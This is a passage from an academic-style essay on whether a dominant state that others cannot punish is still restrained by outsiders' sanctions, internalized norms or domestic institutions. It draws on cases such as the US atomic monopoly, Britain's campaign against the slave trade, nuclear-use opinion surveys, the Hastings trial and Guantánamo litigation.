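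Outcasting has worked against the United States. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in March 2002. The WTO's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, also won a WTO case against the United States, over online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators set the retaliation it could seek at $21 million a year, but the United States did not open its market. Antigua bought too few American goods for its retaliation to exert the kind of pressure the European Union's threat did.

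A powerful state can also obstruct the body that authorizes the exclusion. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Hathaway and Shapiro are right that a sanction need not involve violence, but exclusion works only if the violator wants something the others can withhold, so it would not deter a state that needed nothing from them.

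### Domination by a well-behaved state

The republican theorist Philip Pettit illustrates domination with a slave who has a kindly master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave lives as he pleases only because the master lets him, and so has good reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Hume's creatures, who keep their possessions by permission, are in the same position.

A government that depends on a much stronger state can behave like the slave in this example. It may drop a policy or keep quiet about an abuse before anyone has threatened it. The stronger state's record would then look clean, because it never had to act.

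Critics of this idea point out that power over others is everywhere. Any two neighbours could gang up on a third, but it would be strange to call all three unfree for that reason. They think freedom depends on how likely the harm is, so a very small risk takes away very little of it. Republicans can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that laws and the difficulty of organizing a gang make most neighbours safe enough. Outsiders facing a dominant state would have neither protection. They would also find it hard to judge how likely the state was to turn on them and could do little to change the odds, so even someone who cares only about the risk of harm has a reason to worry.

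Pettit's argument explains why the ability to impose sanctions is worth having even when nobody needs to use it. It also implies that a dominant state can end its domination only by giving up some of its power or giving someone else a real check on it, not by being kinder.

A state beyond punishment may still owe something to outsiders. The sanctions view shows that if nobody can punish a state, even by damaging its reputation, then nobody can enforce its obligations. Concluding that the state has no obligations of justice also requires Hume's premise that justice holds only between parties who can help or hurt each other. Some later philosophers have accepted a similar premise, but it seems to imply that people could do no injustice to someone too severely disabled to help or harm anyone, which few would accept.

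A claim that nobody can enforce may still lead to redress later. In the 1950s British colonial forces in Kenya tortured detainees during the Mau Mau uprising, and the victims had no way to hold Britain accountable. In 2012 the High Court in London allowed test cases brought by three survivors to go to trial. The next year the government expressed regret and agreed to a settlement of £19.9 million covering 5,228 claimants, while still denying liability. By then many of the victims had died and Britain had lost its empire. If a state stayed dominant indefinitely, outsiders could not wait for its power to fade, and they would have to rely on its own courts and its leaders' sense of right and wrong.

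## Whether internalized norms hold a state back when nobody can punish it

Leaders grow up in societies that teach them to see some conduct as normal and some as shameful, and they work with officials who learned the same norms. Constructivists, scholars who study how shared ideas shape what states want, argue that these norms can restrain a state even when nobody can punish it.

### How outside pressure becomes habit

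Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the best-known account of how states internalize norms in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind. A few campaigners first try to persuade governments to adopt it. Once enough states have done so, which Finnemore and Sikkink roughly estimate at about a third, most of the rest follow quickly because their leaders want approval abroad and do not want to look backward. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm. Military academies and law schools teach it, routine procedures incorporate it, and officials no longer think of breaking it as an option, just as few governments today weigh the costs and benefits of bringing back slavery.

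American leaders partly internalized the rule against using nuclear weapons. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They saw it as an obstacle that others had put in their way. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that by the Gulf War of 1991 American leaders had come to hold the taboo themselves. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, yet President George H. W. Bush decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

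Even then, Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked Colin Powell, the country's top general, to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, though both men said they had no intention of ordering any. Powell's staff calculated that it would take many small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one armoured division in the desert. Powell showed Cheney the analysis and then had it destroyed. He evidently found the idea repellent, but he had also just learned from the analysis that it would not work well.

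Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a state with no equal so often fails to get its way. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, put the American share of world military spending in 2006 at 46 per cent, but warn against assuming that such resources bring matching influence.

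Finnemore argues that a strong state can rule much more easily if others accept its leadership as legitimate, because a state that rules by force alone has to keep using force. Only those others can grant that legitimacy, and the strong state has to give them something in return. It usually does so by working through laws and organizations, which then develop procedures and purposes of their own that it cannot easily control.

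A strong state that has proclaimed general principles is also open to charges of hypocrisy, because it will sometimes want to break them. Finnemore thinks a little hypocrisy is useful, because the state can make an exception while still honouring the rule in public, but too much destroys the legitimacy the rules were meant to secure. Henry Farrell and Finnemore later applied this to the United States in an essay that Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) reproduces in part. They argue that hypocrisy is central to Washington's ability to get other countries to accept its actions as legitimate, and that few Americans notice.

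Most of this argument depends on the strong state wanting others to cooperate willingly. Losing legitimacy, like being excluded from trade, would not deter a state that needed nothing from others.

Finnemore makes another claim that does not depend on leverage. In the chapter version of the article, *Legitimacy, hypocrisy, and the social structure of unipolarity* (2012), she points out that a world under Nazi or Soviet dominance would have looked very different from one under American dominance, because the three states would have used the same power for different purposes. That is surely right. But an internalized norm need not be a decent one, since many Nazi officials had thoroughly internalized Nazi norms.

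Internalized norms are hard to detect. If a government's records contain no discussion of an option, its officials may have found it unthinkable or simply had no use for it. The best evidence comes from cases in which a state knew it could gain from breaking a norm and expected little or no punishment.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In those four years it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor threatened to attack unless the Soviet bomb programme stopped. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats this as a puzzle, since anyone could see that the opportunity would not last.

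Several people saw that the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce other states. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the means of making them if one tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and threaten to raze their cities if they refused.

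None of these proposals became policy, and for most of the period the shortage of bombs is enough to explain why. Declassified figures put the American stockpile at 2 weapons at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. According to the historian David Rosenberg, a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each of the early bombs, and through 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them. President Truman did not receive an official count until April 1947, and the number shocked him.

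The Soviet army was the other great obstacle. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million in 1945 to roughly 1.5 million in 1947, and Western Europe was open to a Soviet advance. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but they did not think it would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its troops from entering Western Europe and the Middle East.

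American officials also thought they had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 to be the most likely date.

Truman had scruples about the atomic bomb too. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission, and he told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. During the Berlin crisis of July 1948 he refused to hand custody of the bombs to the armed forces, telling them that the bomb was no ordinary military weapon because its purpose was to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. But that September he assured his defence secretary that he would use it again if he had to, and American plans for war with the Soviet Union depended on the bomb.

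Truman and his advisers seem to have objected more strongly to starting a war than to using the bomb in one. NSC-68, the strategy review they received in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would probably not defeat the Soviet Union. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive." In September 1950, the Air Force suspended the commandant of the Air War College after he told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

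Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) finds that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common in Washington, especially in the Air Force. It extended to Eisenhower, who wondered in a 1953 memorandum to Dulles whether a duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year, when the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps 150.

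Until 1948, the Soviet army and America's shortage of bombs would probably have kept the United States from starting a war with the Soviet Union even if Truman had been entirely ruthless. Domestic politics also discouraged war, since voters wanted their soldiers home. Moral restraint may have mattered more in the early 1950s, when the United States had plenty of bombs, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate against America's allies and, to some extent, against America. The United States therefore had reason to fear the consequences of an attack throughout this period. American leaders repeatedly considered a preventive attack, and moral repugnance was one of their reasons for deciding against it.

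### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is better evidence that a norm can influence a powerful state, because the campaign left Britain poorer and less safe. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and no foreign power would have punished Britain for continuing. Parliament still banned the trade in 1807. For the next sixty years, British governments bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them end it too.

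Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly of disease, and that it cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Norway, the most generous aid donor of the late twentieth century, gave about 1 per cent.

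The patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 per cent of national income in this estimate. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up or lost. The slave trade and the goods British firms supplied to slave traders make up 0.55 per cent, and lost exports to the West Indies 0.54 per cent. Higher sugar prices cost British consumers another 0.24 per cent. The total therefore depends heavily on guesses about how much Britain would have earned if it had continued the trade, and it could be much too high or too low, though the count of deaths depends less on such guesses.

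Many people in Britain knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789 a group of 769 cutlery makers in Sheffield petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. When Parliament freed the slaves in British colonies in 1833, it voted £20 million to compensate their owners, which the government expected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years.

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most people in Britain already thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone acted on that belief. They attribute the change that followed to Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, which denied them many rights. They also feared that God would punish the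 whole nation for slavery. People with these beliefs would oppose slavery even if ending it made sugar more expensive.

Committed abolitionists never came close to a majority. In 1807 the conservative elite conceded abolition largely because it needed to look responsive to the public and found this reform less threatening than extending the vote. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of deal a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who do not much care about a moral cause adopt it to gain legitimacy or votes from those who do. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, which was more than the usual gap between the parties, and governments of both parties found it safer to give them what they wanted.

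This explanation puts much weight on electoral calculation. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of how members of Parliament voted on proposals to end the naval patrols. Principled opposition to the slave trade was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. The two explanations are compatible, since Dissenters campaigned to elect candidates who had pledged to oppose slavery. In either case, the pressure came from inside Britain. Kaufmann and Pape found that foreign campaigners had almost no effect, and that links with French radicals set the British movement back by about ten years.

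The norm had limits. In 1846 Parliament stopped taxing slave-grown sugar more heavily than sugar from British colonies. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and by the late 1840s slave traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

British governments were also more cautious with strong countries than with weak ones. In 1841 Britain asserted a right to check ships flying the American flag, but backed down when the United States objected strongly. French anger forced it to suspend a search agreement in 1845, and in 1858 it called off patrols near Cuba for fear that the United States would seize the island. Britain was less cautious with Portugal and Brazil, which were weaker. Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian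 harbours and burned slave ships there.

The same conviction that led Britain to protect Africans also made it less restrained towards Brazil. Few people today would side with Brazil, which was defending an atrocious trade. But a dominant state with strong moral beliefs will not always choose so good a cause, and nobody could stop it if it chose a bad one. Kaufmann and Pape themselves describe the Dissenters' plans for the people they freed as closer to cultural imperialism than to respect for equals. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes the heroic account of the campaign and advises liberals to use force sparingly.

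### Compliance with the laws of war

Two unusual cases cannot show how often norms restrain states. Wars provide a larger sample, and they are a severe test because each side has strong reasons to cheat.

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) examines whether states complied better with the laws of war when one or both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. It uses a dataset of wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and fellow political scientist Hyeran Jo rated how well each side observed the rules towards each of its enemies, on a four-point scale from full compliance to none. They rated nine subjects separately, including prisoners of war, civilians, poison gas and the bombing of cities.

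Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other governments. Each side also tended to reciprocate the other's behaviour, more so when both had ratified. Compliance was worst where individual soldiers had the most scope to break the rules. A government can control access to its poison gas more easily than it can stop individual soldiers from shooting prisoners.

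The result for democracies may show that their leaders have absorbed the rules, as constructivists would like to claim, or that they fear voters and courts. Morrow prefers to see ratification as a signal that a democracy means to comply, so the treaty may only reveal an intention that the government already had. The finding is also in doubt for the treatment of civilians. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found that states that had ratified the treaties protecting civilians were no less likely than others to kill them on purpose.

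Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, explains why the rules work by enforcement rather than internalized norms, writing that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, summarizes the book that grew out of this research as arguing that a government obeys mainly when it would lose more from the enemy's retaliation than it could gain by cheating.

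The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War depended heavily on the enemy's ability to retaliate. Chilton points out in *Gaming the Laws of War* that Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners but still treated them very differently on its western and eastern fronts. By the historian Christian Streit's count, fewer than 4 per cent of British and American prisoners died in German hands, against more than half of the 5.7 million Soviet prisoners. Britain and the United States held many German prisoners and had ratified the 1929 convention, which the Soviet Union had not. But reciprocity cannot fully explain the difference, because the Soviet Union also took German prisoners and Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as subhuman. A government's beliefs about who deserves protection can make its treatment of prisoners far worse as well as better.

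A dominant state would have little reason to fear retaliation, because its enemies would capture few of its soldiers and could not bomb its cities. Of the two influences Morrow found, only the state's own political character would remain, and in a dictatorship that would not protect outsiders.

### Whether the public has internalized the nuclear taboo

If norms live in a society and not only in its leaders, surveys should be able to find them. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, looked for a nuclear taboo among Americans by giving them a choice like the one that Truman faced in 1945. In their story Iran has attacked the United States, and the president can either invade, at a likely cost of 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Different respondents read about different attacks. CISAC, the Stanford research centre where Sagan works,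 gives the main results:

| Attack on an Iranian city | Iranian civilians killed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 60% approved |
| Nuclear | 2,000,000 | 60% approved |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% preferred it |

A twentyfold increase in deaths made no difference to approval. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that American support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war." The article itself concludes that most of the public "has not internalized" a belief in the taboo, as quoted in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

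More people would approve of a nuclear strike than would choose one themselves. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half of those who read a scenario with 2 million deaths preferred the nuclear strike, while 59 per cent said they would approve if the president had ordered it. Some of that difference is probably loyalty to a president at war. Support for the 1945 bombings has fallen. In a 1945 poll, just over half of Americans endorsed the decision to drop both bombs on Japan. When Sagan and Valentino repeated the question, 28.5 per cent did, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, and a slightly larger share would have preferred a demonstration first. People who regret Hiroshima may still accept something worse today if their own soldiers' lives are at stake.

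*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, conducted online in 2024 with 2,957 Americans. The story varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. When it gave no number, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. That share rose steadily to 50 per cent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth would have used a nuclear weapon to save only 100 soldiers.

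These figures are lower than those of 2017. Fewer people chose to kill 2 million civilians, even with twice as many American lives at stake. The samples differ, so this may not reflect a change in attitudes, but about 70 per cent of all choices in the later study were to continue the ground war, and many respondents gave moral reasons. A substantial minority seems to have something like a taboo, and a larger group is reluctant but gives way as more American lives are at stake.

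That reluctance also depended on the options available. Among people who had to choose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians, 27.6 per cent chose the strike. When the researchers then also offered them a strike that would kill 100,000, support for using either strike rose to 40 per cent. One respondent described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain." An adviser who wanted a president to use a nuclear weapon could exploit this by including a much deadlier option.

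Sagan and Valentino have since tested which arguments change people's minds about a nuclear strike. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, their 2025 study showed respondents arguments for and against a strike side by side. Moral and legal objections had little effect. The warning that other countries might follow the precedent and use nuclear weapons against America or its allies lowered support, even after people had read the counterarguments. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that norms would restrain a dominant state, because the most persuasive argument was about what other countries might do, and Americans would have less reason to fear a precedent if no other country could act on it.

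Leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they may be more cautious than voters. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that if public support for use is so high and so easy to shift, non-use may depend on the restraint of elites, who know more about these weapons and think about them more often. But public opinion can influence elites too. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British members of Parliament and on British and American government employees. Telling them that the public was in favour made them significantly more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons.

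Survey results elsewhere are mixed. National Affairs' *Trigger warning* summarizes four experiments in the United States and India that found high support for nuclear attacks, even by other countries. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian support for using nuclear weapons against NATO did not change significantly after the invasion of Ukraine, despite a stream of threats from prominent Russians. The aversion to using them persisted, although NATO could strike back.

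Hypothetical wars may also make the case for force look stronger than it is in real ones. In Sagan and Valentino's scenario, Iran attacks first, whereas the actual war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reports that approval among Americans has been below 40 per cent ever since.

### Relying on a president's own morality

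On 7 January 2026, days after American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, reporters from The New York Times (2026) asked President Trump whether anything could check his power on the world stage. He replied, "My own morality. My own mind. It's the only thing that can stop me." He said he did not need international law, because he was not looking to hurt people. When a reporter asked whether his administration had to abide by it, he said it did, "but it depends what your definition of international law is." Good Morning America's *Trump says his 'own morality' is limit to his global power* (2026) reports that on the same day he ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations.

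Trump put the case for inner restraint more plainly than most leaders have, but he exaggerated American power, because allies who can leave can still withhold their cooperation. He partly admitted this in the same interview. When asked whether he cared more about obtaining Greenland or preserving NATO, he said that it might be a choice.

For a state that had no other limits, his answer would be correct, and outsiders would have to accept it without being sure what it ruled out. When a reporter asked whether the raid on Venezuela had set a precedent that China might use against Taiwan, Trump said no, because the drugs and migrants coming from Venezuela were a real threat to the United States. The reporter pointed out that China's leaders could say the same about Taiwan. Any government that judges its own conduct can decide, perhaps sincerely, that its own case is different.

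Shaming works less well on a leader who says he does not need international law, because critics can accuse a state of hypocrisy only if it claims to follow the law. Trump did not drop that claim entirely, since he also said that his administration must obey international law as he understands it.

Trump said he wanted to own Greenland because ownership was psychologically important to him, and that "maybe another president would feel differently." He also thought China would leave Taiwan alone while he was president but might attack under a successor. Danes and Taiwanese cannot vote for that successor. If the next president is kinder, they will be safer, but they will still live under what republican theorists call domination.

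Constructivists can fairly object that by an internalized norm they mean one shared by a whole society, not one man's conscience. Such a norm should outlast any leader, and Britain's campaign against the slave trade survived more than a dozen prime ministers. By the 1840s the campaign had its own department in the Foreign Office, and some politicians saw it as a matter of national prestige. A new leader cannot easily reverse a policy with that kind of support.

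Outsiders can also help create a norm. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, published an autobiography in London in 1789 that persuaded many readers to support abolition. After enslaved people in Jamaica revolted in 1831, the planters' reprisals disgusted the British public and hastened emancipation. But Equiano could only persuade, and enslaved Jamaicans had to risk their lives to revolt. Only British voters could bring down a government for neglecting the cause, and when Parliament put cheaper sugar ahead of its antislavery principles in 1846, nobody in West Africa could make it honor them.

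France abolished slavery in its colonies during the Revolution, in the name of the rights of man, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. In Guadeloupe, people who had been free for eight years fought the troops he sent, lost, and were enslaved again until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, where yellow fever was killing the French soldiers, the former slaves won and declared the independence of Haiti in 1804.

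## Whether domestic institutions can protect people outside the state

A state that no foreigner can punish may still be constrained by its own voters, judges, legislators, reporters and soldiers, which is internal accountability in Keohane's sense. Cambodians could not punish the United States in 1973, but Congress cut off the money for bombing their country from 15 August, and the bombing stopped.

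Soldiers and reporters can act for foreigners too. On 16 March 1968 American troops killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some of the survivors, told his crew to shoot the Americans if they opened fire, and got about a dozen people out. The army hid the massacre for more than a year, until a veteran named Ron Ridenhour wrote to members of Congress and the reporter Seymour Hersh broke the story. In 1971 a court martial sentenced Lieutenant William Calley to life imprisonment for murdering 22 people.

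In a Gallup poll, 79 per cent of Americans disapproved of the verdict against Calley. President Nixon moved him from prison to house arrest within days. Calley was the only person convicted, and he was free after about three and a half years.

Citizens may sympathize with the people who did the harm, as they did here, or they may profit from the harm themselves. In the 1830s Georgia's white voters wanted the land of the Cherokee, who were not American citizens. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its own citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers drove out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

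*Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper by the AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026), raises the same doubt about a future United States with a commanding lead in AI. They think it is unclear whether American voters would want to punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if breaking them seemed to benefit the United States.

### Mill on one people governing another

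The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argued that a free country's institutions work badly for foreigners even when its citizens mean well. His example was India, whose government Parliament had taken from the East India Company in 1858 and given to a cabinet minister who answered to Parliament. In the chapter *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, Mill calls this about the worst arrangement possible, though many people thought it an obvious improvement. He says that a government's accountability brings freedom only when it is owed to the people it rules, and that ruling one people while answering to another is despotism.

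John Stuart Mill argued that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, while responsibility to anyone else "is as likely to produce evil as good." British voters knew almost nothing about India, so they could not tell good administration from bad. When they interfered, they often did so to push their own ideas on Indians, such as by demanding Bible lessons in government schools. More often they sided with the British settlers, who had friends at home, spoke the same language and could get their complaints into the newspapers. Ministers who tried to protect Indians from the settlers found it safer to give way.

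Even sympathy for Indians was misdirected, because the Indians who could reach the British public were deposed princes and great landlords, who had often been oppressors themselves. Mill writes that the poor majority, "the silent myriads," received no sympathy.

He was right about the settlers. In 1883 the viceroy, Lord Ripon, proposed to let senior Indian judges try Europeans in country districts. The British in India, helped by newspapers in Britain, protested so loudly that the government gave European defendants the right to a jury that was at least half European or American.

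Mill does credit Parliament with one benefit. When a member challenged an act of the Indian government, officials had to defend themselves in public, and a few well-informed critics might judge them intelligently even if nobody else did. This modest benefit does not depend on most voters caring about foreigners.

Mill's own remedy was a permanent body of trained officials with no duty except to the governed, standing between India and British politics. His model was the East India Company in its last years. The Company had employed him for 35 years, and he judged it generously. Such a body would still answer to nobody in India. Mill accepted this because he thought Indians unready for self-government and believed that a "vigorous despotism" could improve peoples he ranked as less civilized. But his own principle supports letting Indians hold their rulers to account, which he refused to do.

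A dominant state can harm foreigners without governing them, and its voters would know even less about that harm than about its treatment of foreigners it does govern.

### The impeachment of Warren Hastings

Seventy years earlier, the politician Edmund Burke had tried to make Parliament act for Indians. The East India Company, a trading company, had come to rule Bengal, and Warren Hastings governed there from 1772 to 1785. Burke believed the Company's officials were plundering the country.

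Edmund Burke first tried legislation, drafting a bill in 1783 to put the East India Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The minister Charles James Fox introduced it, and it passed the Commons. George III then let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy (Monaghan, 2011, *In Defence of Intrinsic Human Rights*). The Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the government.

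The Company also had money to spend on British politics. Indians had no representation in Parliament, but people who had made fortunes in India did. Paul Benfield, who had grown rich partly by lending to the Nawab of Arcot, an Indian ruler, bought a seat in the Commons in 1780. Monaghan reports that in 1784 a new government board ordered full payment of the Nawab's debts to Benfield and others without investigating whether the debts were genuine.

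Burke then turned to impeachment, in which the Commons prosecute an official and the Lords act as judges. The main charges concerned Hastings's treatment of Indian rulers. He had demanded extra war contributions from Chait Singh, the raja of Benares, and set out to fine him £500,000 for being slow to pay. He had also helped the ruler of Oudh seize the treasure of his mother and grandmother, the Begums.

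Hastings answered that Britain's rights in Benares came from Mughal custom, not acts of Parliament, and that rulers in Asia had always exercised arbitrary power. Burke called this "geographical morality", as if virtues died on crossing the equator, and argued that extortion was the same crime in Bengal as in England. He also argued that no one could have given Hastings arbitrary power, because the Company, the king and Parliament had none to give.

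Burke gave two reasons why Hastings owed an account. The Company's power came from Parliament, so its servants had to answer to Parliament for how they used it. Indians also had a claim of their own. They came before the Lords, he said, "in the name of the Commons of Great Britain, but in their own right." Few have stated more clearly that a domestic court can owe justice to outsiders for their own sake. But Burke admitted in the same speech that nobody could punish the Lords for a corrupt judgment, or the Commons for failing to prosecute, because both shared in the supreme power, which he thought must be unaccountable in any state. The Indians' right therefore depended on Parliament's willingness to hear them.

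The trial of Warren Hastings opened in Westminster Hall on 13 February 1788. Burke took four days to introduce the charges. He wanted the Lords to follow natural justice instead of the technical rules of evidence, but they kept to the rules. They sat for only part of each year, and by March 1794 they had spent 118 days on the case, according to Burke's committee report of that year, in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*. The public had lost interest long before. Lord Cornwallis, who had succeeded Hastings in India, came home and testified that the inhabitants liked Hastings.

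In April 1795 the Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge. A third of those who had attended the opening had died by then, and only 29 had heard enough of the evidence to vote. No more than six found him guilty on any charge. The evidence may have justified the acquittal. Historians such as P. J. Marshall, whom Monaghan quotes, reject Burke's picture of Hastings as a monster, and Hastings had inherited much of the corruption he presided over.

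Hastings spent about £71,000 on his defence, which ruined him, though the Company then gave him a large loan and a pension. A long and expensive trial is a kind of sanction, and later governors knew they could face one, but Hastings's trial brought Indians no compensation.

The trial's role in reforming British rule is disputed, as Monaghan notes, and the larger changes had other causes. An act of 1784, four years before the trial, had put the Company's political business under a government board. Cornwallis raised the pay of revenue officials and stopped them from trading on their own account, which gave them less reason to steal. He also shut Indians out of the higher posts. The Company's near-bankruptcy in the 1770s had cost British taxpayers and shareholders money, and they had wanted it better run for years. Their interest in curbing corruption therefore roughly coincided with that of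 Indians.

Britain's domestic institutions did not protect people in India from conquest. The India Act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest there were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation," but Lord Wellesley conquered much of India from 1798 onward. The East India Company's directors turned against him mainly because his wars increased its debts, and an attempt in the Commons to impeach him failed.

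### American detention after 2001

The United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a modern test case, with stronger courts and a freer press. It held about 780 foreigners at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran secret prisons where interrogators used waterboarding and other forms of torture. Both policies had changed a great deal by 2009, and scholars disagree about why.

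Jack Goldsmith headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004 and withdrew its most notorious opinion on interrogation. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that reporters, human rights lawyers, inspectors general, Congress and the courts watched the president more closely than in any earlier war. They built on one another's work, as when a leak led to a lawsuit, the lawsuit forced the release of documents, and the documents led to hearings. The CIA's own inspector general wrote a damning report on interrogation in 2004. In Goldsmith's account, President Obama kept much of the Bush administration's counterterrorism policy because this pressure had already changed it.

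Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law does little to constrain a president. Courts and legislatures know less than the president, act more slowly and tend to defer in an emergency. In their view, politics constrains the president instead, through elections, public opinion and the need to be believed.

The US Supreme Court ruled against the government several times. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004) it ruled that foreigners at Guantánamo could ask a federal judge to review their detention. On the same day, in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, it ruled that an American citizen detained by the military as an enemy fighter must have a fair chance to dispute the accusation before a neutral decision-maker. Within four months the government sent that citizen, Yaser Hamdi, home to Saudi Arabia on condition that he give up his citizenship. The foreigners' cases went to military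 panels, which ruled against all but 38 of the first 558 men. In 2005 Congress tried to bar the foreigners at Guantánamo from federal court.

*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) had a quicker effect. The court struck down the military commissions that President Bush had set up to try prisoners, and held that an article of the Geneva Conventions forbidding cruel treatment applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The second holding exposed interrogators to prosecution under American law. In September 2006 Bush announced that he had moved the last fourteen prisoners out of the CIA's secret prisons. Posner and Vermeule's view does not explain this case well, because the officials were worried about criminal liability, not the next election. But Congress then gave the government much of what it wanted. Within four months of the ruling, it passed a law that authorized commissions for foreigners only, narrowed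 the definition of war crimes and again barred the prisoners from federal court.

In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that barred foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from challenging their detention in court. It ruled by five votes to four that the Constitution guaranteed them that right. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian whom the United States had seized in Bosnia, won his case that November and left for France in May 2009, after more than seven years in detention. Researchers at Seton Hall University's law school found that prisoners won 59 per cent of the first 34 cases after the ruling. An appeals court then told judges to give more weight to the government's evidence, and prisoners won only one of the next twelve cases.

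By the time of *Boumediene*, more than 500 men had already left Guantánamo, nearly all without a court order. Those with influential governments tended to leave first. All nine British prisoners were home by January 2005, including Shafiq Rasul, who was released before *Rasul v. Bush* was decided. Many Yemenis stayed for another decade or longer. This pattern fits Posner and Vermeule better, but Goldsmith can reply that the government released some men because it did not want to defend their detention to a judge, and both explanations are probably right for different prisoners.

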